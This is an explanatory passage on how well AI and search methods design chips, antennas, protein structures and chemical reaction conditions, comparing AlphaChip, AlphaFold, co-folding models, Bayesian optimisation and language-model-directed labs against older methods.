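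Annealing beat AlphaChip on proxy cost in six of nine combinations of design and chip technology, and on wire length in seven. Timing results were mixed. On the two larger designs, human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of six cases. At 7 nanometres, AlphaChip's total lateness on BlackParrot was 1,449 nanoseconds, compared with 425 for annealing, 357 for the expert and 240 for Cadence, so Google's objection about old technology does not explain the gap.

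The team also ran the one test block Google has published, a 7-nanometre version of Ariane. AlphaChip reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than Google's published 0.787, which suggests the team had trained it properly. Annealing reached 0.750 with 14% less estimated wire. Cadence's placer used 21% less wire than AlphaChip and finished in about a minute, while AlphaChip took 55 hours.

The wire length differences are more reliable than the timing differences. The team trained AlphaChip from scratch three times on Ariane with identical settings, including the random seed, and total lateness was 164, 228 and 355 nanoseconds, so a single timing result means little. Wire length varied by only about 1.5% over nine runs, so differences of 14% or more are much larger than the noise.

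The team then compared every pair among 30 AlphaChip layouts with low proxy costs. Ignoring ties, the layout with the lower proxy cost had shorter wires in about 70% of pairs, but better total timing in only about 55%, slightly better than chance. Goldie and colleagues had objected to an earlier version of this test because it left out the poor layouts. The objection is fair for the proxy as a whole, which may still separate bad layouts from good ones. But a search spends its last and most compute-intensive hours among good layouts, where the proxy is almost no help in predicting timing.

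### What private data leaves unsettled

In Google's own blind study in May 2020, engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks by their final quality, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. Against another, it won on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. Its layouts also ranked first more often than those made by human experts.

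This is hard to reconcile with Cadence's clear lead in San Diego. Newer software explains little of the difference, because Cadence's 2019 version did nearly as well on Ariane as the 2021 version. Perhaps TPU blocks suit AlphaChip, especially after training on 20 of them. Nobody outside Google can check this, because the blocks are private and the software licences prevented Google from publishing comparisons with the commercial tools. Communications of the ACM asked Google and DeepMind for benchmark results and did not get them.

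Google used 10, 15 and then 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive generations of TPU. Markov suggests that a company may use its own tool on unimportant blocks even if other tools are better. Goldie and colleagues call this suggestion absurd for a product worth billions of dollars, and say that the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts. The growing use is good evidence that the layouts meet Google's requirements, but it does not show how well a commercial tool or a well-tuned annealer would have done on the same blocks.

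The released model has a similar problem because Google has not published its training blocks, so outsiders cannot rule out that they included a test design. As of November 2025, the San Diego team knew of no published reproduction of the *Nature* results by anyone outside Google. Other researchers have replicated the team's annealing results.

On the public evidence, reinforcement learning has not improved on older methods of macro placement.

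### Surrogate models

AlphaChip's proxy is a fixed formula. Engineers can also use a *surrogate model*, a fast approximation trained on past simulations. They might simulate 10,000 designs, train a neural network to predict the results, and use it to score millions of new designs, each in milliseconds.

A surrogate that fits its simulation data exactly can still lead a search to a bad design. Suppose engineers simulate a wing tilted at 0, 4 and 8 degrees to the airflow and get lift coefficients of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. A straight-line surrogate fits all three points exactly. If a search for the highest lift can choose any angle up to 30 degrees, it will choose 30, where the line predicts a coefficient of 3.2. A real wing typically stalls at around 15 degrees and loses much of its lift. The search chooses an angle where the surrogate is most wrong because the predicted lift is also highest there.

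Random errors have a similar effect. Suppose 1,000 designs close to the training data all have a true quality of 100, and the surrogate's errors there have a standard deviation of 1. Another 1,000 designs, far from the data, have a true quality of 90, and the errors there have a standard deviation of 10. The largest of 1,000 random errors is about 3.2 standard deviations above average, so the highest predicted score is about 103 among the nearby designs and 122 among the distant ones. The search therefore picks a distant design, with a true quality of 90. This is the optimiser's curse again, but worse, because the search tends to pick designs from the region where the errors are largest.

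The usual remedy is to simulate the chosen design, add the result to the training data and retrain the surrogate. Engineers can also keep the search close to designs they have already simulated, or lower a design's predicted score where the surrogate is uncertain. These precautions require extra simulations or rule out unusual designs, some of which may be the best. Chemists face the same choice when they pick experiments one at a time.

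Later steps in chip design can also invalidate a surrogate's predictions. Mirhoseini and colleagues describe a 2019 system that learned to predict design-rule violations from macro positions and used annealing to reduce them. They point out that placement and routing software then optimises the layout further and can change it so much that the prediction no longer applies.

### The cost of dimensions

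Surrogates are attractive because the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of variables. A design with ten variables, each with ten possible values, has 10¹⁰ versions. Simulating them all at 1,000 a day would take about 27,000 years, and adding an eleventh variable would increase that to about 270,000 years.

Gradients avoid this enumeration. A gradient shows how much the score changes when each variable changes slightly, so a search knows which way to move. The simplest way to estimate it is to run one simulation of the current design and one more for each variable:

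$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x)}{h}$$

Here *f* is the score, *x* the current design, and *x* + *h e_i* the same design with variable *i* increased by a small amount *h*. With ten variables, each step takes 11 simulations, so 50 steps take 550, or about half a day's work.

With a million variables, this would again be too slow. The adjoint method, common in aerodynamics, works backwards through the simulation's equations to find the whole gradient. This takes roughly as much computation as one more simulation, however many variables there are.

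RePlAce shows how much computing time gradients can save. It treats components as electric charges that repel one another, and follows the gradient of a formula that combines wire length and crowding. The BlackParrot chip design has at least 686,000 standard cells with two coordinates each, so RePlAce had to choose well over a million coordinates. RePlAce took 19 minutes on one processor, and its layout had shorter wires than AlphaChip's.

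Gradients also have drawbacks, because they lead to the nearest good design, which may not be the best one, and they need a score that changes smoothly. Mirhoseini and colleagues say an advantage of reinforcement learning is that it can optimise scores that have no usable gradients. Congestion and timing, for example, are hard to write as smooth formulas.

Known physics can remove variables altogether. The drag on a sphere in a slow, steady flow of air depends on its diameter *L*, the speed *v*, and the air's density ρ and viscosity μ. Ten values of each would need 10,000 simulations. But once engineers divide the drag by ρ*v*²*L*², the result depends only on one combination of the four, the Reynolds number:

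$$Re = \frac{\rho v L}{\mu}$$

Ten simulations at different Reynolds numbers then cover the same range about as well as the 10,000. This relationship follows from the units of the quantities, so a surrogate does not have to learn it from data.

### Designs that engineers built and measured

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, launched in March 2006, carried the first computer-evolved hardware in space. Its three small satellites had radio antennas made of a few bent wires that looked like unfolded paper clips. Gregory Hornby, Jason Lohn and their colleagues evolved the wire shapes, using an electromagnetic simulator to score them.

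The team built and tested its best designs, which outperformed an antenna that the mission's contractor had designed by hand. The team reported an efficiency of 93% for a pair of evolved antennas, against 38% for a pair of the contractor's. When NASA changed the satellites' orbit, the antennas had to send their signal in different directions, so the team changed the scoring function and evolved a new design in less than a month.

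The simulator was accurate enough for this because the equations for radio waves around a thin wire are well understood. A design made of a few bent wires also has few variables, so the search could run the simulator itself instead of a surrogate model.

In December 2024, Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues published a method for designing metal structures in high-frequency radio chips, a problem with many more variables. Engineers normally start from a few regular shapes and adjust their dimensions. The new method allows almost any shape and uses a neural network in place of a simulator to predict how each one will affect radio waves. It produces a design in minutes, and the team built and measured working circuits to test it.

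Even a coarse grid of 16 by 16 squares, each either metal or empty, allows 2²⁵⁶ patterns, as many as there are possible SHA-256 hashes. But changing one square usually only slightly changes how the structure affects radio waves, so a neural network can learn from a tiny sample of the patterns to predict the effects of others.

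## Protein structure prediction and the limits of data

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which are small molecules of 20 kinds. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment takes months to years. The AI systems that now predict most protein shapes learn from shapes that experimenters have already measured. They hardly search for the shape with the lowest energy, even though a chain tends to settle where its energy is low. Their predictions are much worse where measurements are scarce.

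### Levinthal's paradox

In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a chain of 150 amino acids could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes. A far more cautious count allows each amino acid only three positions, giving 3¹⁵⁰, or about 4 × 10⁷¹ shapes. A chain that tried ten trillion of these a second would need about 10⁵¹ years to try them all, yet many proteins fold in under a second.

Levinthal concluded that proteins can't be searching at random. A few neighbouring amino acids can curl into a stable turn or spiral before the rest of the chain is in place. Each step like this lowers the energy and leaves fewer shapes to try. If every amino acid could find its place independently, with three tries each, the chain would need 450 tries. Real folding is harder, because distant parts of the chain also have to fit together. But it is much closer to Silva's problems with a small coupling width,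 where partial progress improves the score, than to those with a large one.

This does not make every chain easy. In a popular simplified model, the chain is a string of beads on a cubic grid, and each bead either repels water or doesn't. The best shape has the most contacts between water-repelling beads. In 1998, Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in *Protein folding in the hydrophobic-hydrophilic (HP) model is NP-complete* that finding this shape is NP-hard.

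Real proteins avoid the worst case because natural selection has kept chains that fold quickly and reliably. A chain that tangles is useless or harmful to a cell. A chain that encoded a hard puzzle would probably get stuck in a suboptimal shape, as a computer search would. Even natural proteins don't always reach their lowest energy. Alpha-1 antitrypsin, a protein in human blood, works in a shape that is not its most stable one.

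### How AlphaFold 2 uses related sequences

Evolution also left evidence about protein shapes. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 20 touches a negatively charged one at position 85. If a mutation makes position 20 negative, the two repel each other and the protein may stop working, unless position 85 becomes positive. Among hundreds of related proteins from different species, the two positions therefore tend to change together. A program can use this pattern to predict that they probably touch, although they are 65 places apart in the chain.

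*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 turns such patterns into coordinates. The system first finds related sequences and aligns them in a table with one row per sequence and one column per position. A second table describes how each pair of positions relates in space. The network passes information back and forth between the two tables through 48 blocks of layers.

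Part of this work makes the pairs consistent with one another. If positions A and B are 5 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and B and C are 6 apart, then A and C can be at most 11 apart. The network updates each pair using the other two sides of the triangles it belongs to. A final module treats each amino acid as a free-floating rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves and rotates them into place. The network feeds the result back in and repeats the process, refining the shape each time.

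AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, using entries released by the end of April 2018. The archive covered around 100,000 unique proteins when Jumper and colleagues wrote. At six months each, measuring that many would take 50,000 years of work. Training took about 11 days on 128 processor cores. Even if the chips had run at top speed throughout, they would have performed under 10²² operations, less than a fifty-thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4.

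The team also used an early version of the network to predict shapes for about 350,000 sequences with no known structure. It then trained a new network on the confident predictions together with real structures, which improved accuracy considerably. So computation can produce some useful training data here, although the method still relied on real sequences and on a network that had learned from real structures.

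### The 2020 result and the plateau since

CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) is a blind test that runs every two years. The organisers collect protein structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published, and ask entrants to predict them from the sequences alone. In 2020 AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method, leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of each chain. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. On 3,144 newer chains without a close match in the training data, AlphaFold 2's median error by the same measure was 1.46 ångströms.

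Decades of experiments had covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, according to Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*. AlphaFold could predict a typical protein's structure in about a minute on one graphics processor, so the team ran it on almost all human proteins.

Predictions for single proteins now have little room to improve. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report that accuracy barely changed between the 2022 and 2024 rounds of CASP, even though DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 in between. They think most predictions now match experiments about as closely as experimental error allows. For three of the 2024 targets, the predictions even suggested possible corrections to the measured structure. The weak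 predictions are mostly for large proteins.

The structures of protein complexes, which are groups of proteins that bind together, are harder to predict. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, the leading teams in 2024 predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy. They beat AlphaFold's default settings partly by generating huge numbers of candidate structures and selecting among them. But when the organisers gave every team about 8,000 candidates for many of the targets, the best results generally did not improve. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports that a collaboration including DeepMind has since added almost two million complexes that AlphaFold predicted with high confidence to its public database.

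When no similar structure was available, almost all the 2024 predictions for RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, were poor, and deep learning did no better than older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the archive holds far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. In 2024 it released just 116 entries containing only RNA.

CASP (2026) describes the 2024 results as a performance plateau, and its 2026 round focused on problems that deep learning has not solved. Xinhua (2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin ranked first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs and picks the best result. The report gives rankings but no accuracy figures, so it does not show whether the plateau has ended.

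### Has AI solved an intractable problem?

AlphaFold's success is good evidence against the argument that NP-hardness makes useful problems impractical to solve. Biologists wanted the shapes of natural proteins, and worst-case hardness turned out to matter very little for predicting them.

Jumper and colleagues say their network, AlphaFold, produces the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. Finding the lowest energy of an arbitrary chain is a different task, and AlphaFold's results are not evidence that AI can do it. To make its prediction, the network does not simulate the chain folding or search for an energy minimum. A short energy calculation at the end corrects errors in the chemical bonds but does not make the overall shape more accurate.

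The developers of AlphaFold 2 found that its accuracy falls substantially when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences, while having more than 100 adds little. They also tested it without two large sequence databases, mostly of proteins from microbes in soil, seawater and similar places. Removing either one lowered accuracy on the 2020 targets by less than one point out of 100, but removing both lowered it by 6.1 points, with most of the loss in a few proteins. A protein chain designed to encode a hard puzzle could have no related sequences for the network to use.

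### Unfamiliar drug molecules

Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a pocket in a protein. Chemists call such a molecule a *ligand*, and its position and orientation in the pocket its *pose*. AlphaFold 3 and several similar systems predict the protein's structure and the ligand's pose together, an approach called *co-folding*. The archive contains many proteins but few examples of most drug-like molecules, and no table of related sequences shows how a new molecule will bind.

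In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1 on protein–ligand systems released after the models' training cutoff of 30 September 2021. Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 of these systems, and each model made 25 predictions per system. A prediction counted as a success if the ligand was within 2 ångströms of its measured pose and its distances to the surrounding protein were also accurate.

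For each system, the team searched the archive for the most similar older one and calculated

$$\text{similarity} = \text{pose overlap} \times \text{pocket coverage}$$

Pose overlap measures how far two ligands fill the same space with the same chemical features. Pocket coverage is the share of the new pocket that lines up with the old one. An overlap of 60% in a pocket with 50% coverage gives a similarity of 30%.

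All four models did worse as similarity fell. IPT's *Co-Folding Models* describes the decline as nearly linear and reports a success rate of about 20% on the most novel poses. Few systems are that novel. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, a version of the benchmark without the most common ligands, has only 76 systems with similarity below 20%, compared with 477 above 80%. With 76 systems, a measured success rate of 20% could easily be off by nine points either way.

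Škrinjar and colleagues checked whether the unfamiliar systems are just harder with docking, an older method that fits a ligand into a pocket using approximate physics. Given the measured shape of the protein, docking did about equally well at every level of similarity, which shows that the unfamiliar poses are not physically unusual. This does not make docking the better tool, because in real projects nobody has that shape beforehand.

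Another comparison suggests that the models may get familiar cases right by reproducing poses similar to those in their training data. The team placed each new ligand using the ligand from the most similar older system as a template, then made small adjustments. On familiar systems, this method came quite close to AlphaFold 3's performance, especially when only the ligand's position counted. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) examined three complexes from the benchmark in more detail and also found that the models tended to predict poses resembling those in the training set.

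More sampling did not solve the problem. Success still fell as similarity to the training data fell, even when the best of the 25 predictions was picked using the correct answer. Picking by the models' confidence scores was often little better than picking at random. Adding rules of physics to Boltz-1 removed most of the impossible results, such as overlapping atoms, but did not make unfamiliar poses more accurate.

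More data of the same kind did not help much either. Boltz-2 trained on over 25,000 additional archive entries, so more of the test systems resembled its training data. But at a given level of similarity to the training data, it was not noticeably better than Boltz-1.

*MIRAGE* (2026) measured familiarity by protein instead of by pose, using 50 familiar and 50 novel targets. Without related sequences, Boltz-2 placed the ligand correctly in 33 of the familiar targets and only 1 of the novel ones. Adding related sequences raised the novel count to 23 and left the familiar count at 33. Related sequences can therefore make up for much of what a model lacks on an unfamiliar protein, but there is no equivalent for an unfamiliar ligand.

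### Later systems and private data

The strongest reply so far comes from Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-design company that helped to develop AlphaFold 3. It says its newer model, IsoDDE, is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the least familiar systems in Runs N' Poses. The blogger Dubach gives the figures as 50% for IsoDDE and about 23% for AlphaFold 3. If both models ran on the 76 systems that Polaris lists, IsoDDE succeeded on 38 and AlphaFold 3 on about 17, a difference too large to be chance.

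The decline on unfamiliar poses is therefore not a fixed limit of the approach. But these are the company's own figures, and its announcement does not describe the training data, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from a better design or more measurements.

Drug companies hold many measurements that the public archive lacks. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* explains that several fund OpenFold, an academic project that builds open versions of AlphaFold, partly to avoid depending on Google. IRIB News, relaying a report in *Nature*, says that a consortium trained OpenFold3 on more than 20,000 private structures and that it clearly outperformed models trained on public data. The British project OpenBind aims to measure 500,000 protein–ligand complexes in five years, about 270 a day, and publish them.

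Predicting how tightly a ligand binds is harder still. In the 2024 CASP round, the best ranking of ligands by binding strength had a correlation of 0.42 with the measured ranking, which means it put about 71% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the entrants the measured structures did not improve their rankings. Isomorphic Labs claims that IsoDDE beats all other deep-learning methods on this task and can beat the best physics-based methods on other tests.

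### Antibodies, moving proteins and single mutations

An antibody is a protein that the immune system makes to stick to a particular target, such as part of a virus. The body develops a new one within weeks, so the amino acids of the antibody and its target have not changed together over a long shared history. CASP calls complexes of antibodies and their targets a major failure area for deep learning. In 2024 the most successful team combined a physics-based docking program with extensive sampling from AlphaFold, and still did poorly on three of eight complexes. Isomorphic Labs says IsoDDE makes 2.3 times as many highly accurate antibody predictions as AlphaFold 3 on a test of 334 complexes.

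Many proteins also must change shape to work, but the archive mostly holds static structures. The 2024 round included ten targets with several distinct shapes. The assessors counted five as partial successes, but only one prediction of a previously unknown shape was highly accurate. Another task was to predict the range of positions of a short flexible link between two parts of a protein. None of the 35 entries came close to matching both kinds of measurement the assessors had.

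Changing one amino acid can stop a protein from binding a drug, yet it barely alters the table of related sequences. Škrinjar and colleagues cite a study in which co-folding models failed to account for mutations in the binding pocket that should have disrupted binding. But in the 2022 CASP round, several teams correctly predicted that one mutation would make parts of a protein swap places, an effect nobody had seen before.

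### Simulation as a source of data

AlphaZero could generate its own training data because the rules of chess score every game exactly. A co-folding model can produce millions of poses as easily, but there are no comparable rules for determining which are right. Measuring poses experimentally is slow, and the alternative is to calculate them from physics.

Molecular dynamics simulates a protein's motion by computing the forces on every atom, moving the atoms slightly and repeating. Each step covers about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), so simulating one millisecond takes 500 billion steps. One graphics processor can simulate very roughly a microsecond a day for a small protein in water. At that speed, a millisecond takes nearly three years.

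Physical simulation can work for small proteins. In *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (2011), Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues used a purpose-built supercomputer to simulate 12 proteins of up to 80 amino acids, and most folded repeatedly into the right shape. But these were among the fastest-folding proteins known. Jumper and colleagues write that simulation has proved very challenging even for proteins of moderate size, because it takes so much computation and because the physics is hard to model accurately enough.

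Small errors matter because the balance between two shapes depends exponentially on their energies. If shapes A and B have free energies *G*_A and *G*_B, the protein spends its time in them in the ratio

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = e^{-(G_A - G_B)/RT}$$

where *R* is the gas constant and *T* the temperature. At room temperature *RT* is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole. An error of one kilocalorie per mole therefore makes the ratio wrong by a factor of about five. The whole difference between a folded protein and an unfolded one is often only 5 to 10 kilocalories per mole, left over after much larger effects cancel out. The same formula governs how much of the time a drug stays attached.

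Researchers have begun to train models on simulations anyway. *Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with generative deep learning* (Lewis, Hempel and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents BioEmu, a model trained on over 200 milliseconds of simulated motion, along with measured structures and stabilities. One graphics processor simulating a microsecond a day would take about 550 years to produce that much motion. The trained model produces thousands of samples an hour and predicts energy differences to within about one kilocalorie per mole. It handles single proteins but not their complexes with drugs.

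Boltz-2's training data also included simulations, but they did not noticeably improve its results on unfamiliar poses. This is probably because such simulations usually start from structures already in the archive, so they show how known complexes move but add few new ones.

Simulating new complexes in bulk is practical only if short runs are enough. OpenBind hopes to measure 500,000 complexes. Simulating a microsecond of each would occupy 10,000 graphics processors for 50 days. Simulating a millisecond of each would take the same processors 137 years, and many drugs stay attached to their targets for minutes or hours. Faster chips and learned shortcuts will reduce the computing time, but they won't correct a flawed energy formula. A model trained on the simulations would learn the formula's errors too, and finding those errors requires measurements of real complexes.

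## Chemical reactions optimised by experiment

Chemists can rarely calculate how well a reaction will work, so they have to run it and measure the result. They usually score it by its *yield*, the amount of product as a percentage of the maximum the starting materials could make. To raise the yield, they change the catalyst, solvent, temperature or concentrations. Each score requires an experiment, and a search often needs hundreds of them, according to *Bayesian Optimization for Chemical Reactions*.

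Chemists often change one thing at a time, which can miss good combinations. Suppose catalyst A yields 60% in water and 50% in alcohol, while catalyst B yields 40% in water and 90% in alcohol. A chemist who starts with A in water will find that changing only the solvent or only the catalyst lowers the yield, and may never try B in alcohol. In Silva's terms, the coupling width is 2, because both choices have to change together.

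### Bayesian optimisation step by step

Bayesian optimisation is a way to choose experiments using a surrogate model that estimates its own uncertainty. It works in a loop:

1. Run a few experiments, often chosen at random.
2. Fit the model to all the results so far. The usual model, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar conditions give similar yields. For every untested set of conditions it predicts a mean yield and a standard deviation, which grows with distance from the conditions already tested.
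3. Calculate the *expected improvement* of each untested set. This is the average amount by which it would beat the best yield so far, counting zero whenever it falls short.
4. Run the experiment with the highest expected improvement, and return to step 2 with the new result.

If the predicted mean is μ, the standard deviation is σ and the best yield so far is *y*\*, then

$$EI = (\mu - y^*)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - y^*}{\sigma}$$

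Here φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ(*z*) is the area under the curve to the left of *z*.

Suppose the best yield so far is 75%, and the model predicts 70% ± 10 for one candidate and 74% ± 2 for another. Both predictions are half a standard deviation below the best yield, so each candidate has a 31% chance of beating it. The expected improvement is −5 × 0.309 + 10 × 0.352, or about 2.0 points, for the first candidate and −1 × 0.309 + 2 × 0.352, or about 0.4 points, for the second. The program tries the first candidate, despite its lower predicted yield, because if it does beat the record, it will probably do so by more. If the result is only 68%, the refitted model becomes more certain about similar conditions, and the second candidate may be next.

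Bayesian optimisation visits uncertain places deliberately, since a measurement there corrects the model.

### Fifty chemists against an optimiser

*Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis* (Shields, Stevens and colleagues, 2021) compared Bayesian optimisation with human experts. The test reaction joins two ring-shaped molecules with a palladium catalyst. The options were 12 ligands (molecules that attach to the palladium and change how it behaves), 4 bases, 4 solvents, 3 temperatures and 3 concentrations. The team ran all 1,728 combinations in advance, so it knew the best result available.

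Fifty chemists and engineers from the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb and four universities then played an online game. In each of up to 20 rounds, they picked five experiments and saw the measured yields. They could not look anything up. The optimiser played 50 times by the same rules, starting each time from five random experiments.

Twenty-eight of the 50 people came within 1% of the maximum yield. Every run of the optimiser reached the maximum, typically within 50 experiments. Fifty experiments picked at random would include one of the three best combinations about 8% of the time.

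Players made better first choices than random selection, but after the fifth round the optimiser was ahead on average. Many players stopped early, which lowered their average, so Shields and colleagues also calculated it as if everyone who stopped had reached 100% in the next round. The optimiser did about as well as the players even under this unrealistically generous assumption.

The three best combinations all used CgMe-PPh, an unconventional ligand that chemists might not think of trying. The optimiser started with no data on this reaction, but the team had tuned its settings on six other reactions. They had also described each molecule by properties calculated from quantum mechanics, so the model could learn that ligands with similar properties behave alike. Starting the optimiser from the players' first choices instead of random ones improved its early results but made little difference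 to its final ones.

### One set of conditions for many reactions

Chemists often want conditions that work for many starting materials, not just one pair. Angello, Rathore and colleagues searched for such conditions in *Closed-loop optimization of general reaction conditions for heteroaryl Suzuki-Miyaura coupling* (2022). They studied a reaction that drug chemists often use to join two rings.

The full search space was far too large, so the team reduced it first. A program picked 54 representative halides, which supply one of the two rings, from about 5,400 that are commercially available. After further selection, 11 pairs of starting materials remained. The team also cut the conditions to 48 combinations of catalyst, base, solvent and temperature, which left 528 possible reactions.

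The score of a set of conditions was its average yield over all 11 pairs, so measuring it exactly took 11 experiments. To save experiments, the model predicted the missing yields. It chose conditions by their probability of beating the best average, and chose starting materials by how uncertain its yield prediction was. A robot ran the reactions and returned the yields.

The search took five rounds and covered about 300 reactions, more than half of the reduced space. In simulations it needed about half as many reactions as random selection. This reduction is useful, but much smaller than the one the team achieved by narrowing the options beforehand.

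The best conditions gave an average yield of 72% on the 11 pairs, compared with 64% for a widely used recipe from 2009. On 20 new pairs, chosen to differ from the first 11, the new conditions averaged 46% and the old recipe 21%. Chemists need a yield of about 10% to isolate a product, and the new conditions achieved this for 19 of the 20 pairs, compared with 11 for the old recipe. The new conditions used the same solvent as the old recipe, but a different ligand and base, and a temperature of 100°C instead of 60°C.

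### GPT-5 in a robotic laboratory

Both studies used statistical models that only predict yields. Language models can also read papers, explain their choices and suggest new ingredients, and laboratories have begun to use them to direct experiments.

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced the largest of the examples here. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe it in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. The experiment used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells, in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and *lysate*, which is the contents of broken-up bacteria. GPT-5 designed plates of 78 mixtures with four copies of each, and Ginkgo's robots made them, measured the protein and returned the results.

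In six months the laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures, 29,527 of them in the six main rounds. The best one made a fluorescent test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the baseline of $698, which was calculated from a recipe that Olsen and others had published in August 2025. The amount of protein per litre rose by 27%.

Smith and colleagues say that people mainly prepared materials and loaded the machines. But people also wrote the robots' protocols and made several changes along the way:

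- They altered the stock solutions after GPT-5 noted that copies of the same mixture varied by more than 40%.
- They bought some of the extra reagents that GPT-5 suggested.
- After the third round, they switched to a different DNA design and improved the lysate.
- For the fourth round, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper with the baseline recipe.

Performance jumped in the fourth round, and the study cannot separate the effects of these changes.

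By the published figures, the new mixture costs about $1,283 a litre, 23% less than the baseline's $1,676. The extra protein per litre accounts for the rest of the 40% saving. About five sixths of the saving per litre comes from using less lysate and DNA. The standard protocol fixed the amounts of both, so GPT-5 probably did not choose them. It did choose the other ingredients, which may have helped the mixture make more protein from less lysate. Some of the increase in protein may instead come from Ginkgo's lysate, because the baseline figures come from the earlier paper and not from a new test in the same laboratory.

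The team tried one of its best mixtures on 12 other proteins. A standard test detected six of them, and a more sensitive test detected nine. The two companies paid for the work and employed everyone who wrote the paper. The paper reports no replication by outsiders and no comparison in which an ordinary optimiser directed the same robots. The study therefore shows that a language model can direct a large and successful series of experiments, but not that it did so better than Bayesian optimisation would have.

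### Language models against Bayesian optimisation

Chemists already have strong purpose-built optimisers, as *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) points out, so beating random search would prove little about a language model. Several teams have compared language models with these optimisers on reactions that had already been measured, so that every method chooses from the same options.

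*Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with Bayesian optimisation on six sets of reactions. Leading language models matched or outperformed Bayesian optimisation on the five sets with a single objective, and their advantage grew when good conditions were rare. Bayesian optimisation did better on the sixth, where the aim was to get more of one product and less of another.

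All six sets let the search vary at least one starting material as well as the conditions, and in most of them a different starting material gives a different product. In the usual task, a chemist needs a particular product and cannot switch to a starting material that gives another one. Language models also learn general chemistry from text, including which starting materials react easily, so the tests may favour them.

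*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a less favourable result when it compared five newer language models with statistical optimisers on seven datasets from chemistry, biology and materials science. The language models beat the best statistical method on two datasets but fell short on the other five, and no set-up clearly beat even the average statistical method across all seven.

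To measure how much the models' chemical knowledge helped, the team gave them the same problems in three forms. One included the full chemical names and properties, another replaced the names with generic labels, and the last removed all the chemistry. The chemical information saved about one batch of experiments on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.2 batches lost to 2.6 saved. Performance was often similar with and without the names, which suggests that the models were using the chemical properties and not just recalling published results.

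Prior knowledge was sometimes harmful. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided CgMe-PPh, the ligand in the three best combinations that Shields and colleagues had found. They still avoided it when given more time to reason or a statistical tool.

The models also explored too little. They mentioned exploration in their written reasoning in 92% of cases, but kept choosing experiments close to those already in the prompt. Stating an intention to explore did not correlate with how new the chosen experiments were. A tool that reported the statistical model's uncertainty helped somewhat, and hiding the earlier results from the language model restored exploration. MacKnight and colleagues had found that language models explored more than Bayesian optimisation, but they measured how evenly a search spread its choices over the menu, not how far each choice was from earlier ones.

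Studies also disagree about whether language models learn from the results at all. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, found that models performed no differently when given randomly shuffled results instead of the real ones. Akke and colleagues found the opposite problem, that models react too strongly to new data. Their test relies on the fact that a rational person's next change of mind is unpredictable, since anyone who expects to become less confident in a ligand tomorrow should already be less confident today. The models' changes of mind were partly predictable, because strong beliefs tended to weaken after the next results. Gupta and colleagues used different tasks, on genes and molecular properties, which may explain part of the difference.

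One compromise is to let the language model suggest the first experiments and a Bayesian optimiser choose the rest. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) cites work by Cissé and others in which such a hybrid beat Bayesian optimisation alone, although a language model alone sometimes did as well or better. Another hybrid, CICERO, beat both of its components, but only on artificial test functions. Results from Shields and colleagues suggest that good first experiments may save a few rounds without changing the final yield.

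### Ceilings, noise and the menu

A yield cannot exceed 100%. The three best combinations that Shields and colleagues measured already reach essentially that, so better AI could find them in fewer experiments but could not raise the yield. Angello and colleagues averaged 46% on new pairs, which could at most slightly more than double. Gains of a few percentage points still matter in a long synthesis, since raising the yield of each of ten steps from 90% to 95% raises the overall yield from 35% to 60%.

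When yields are near their maximum, the remaining differences between conditions can be smaller than the measurement noise. When Angello and colleagues' robot repeated a reaction, the yield varied by about 2%, compared with 10% to 15% when human experts repeat one. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, it takes 32 runs of each of two sets of conditions for a 1-point difference between them to equal twice its standard error. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it takes 800 runs of each.

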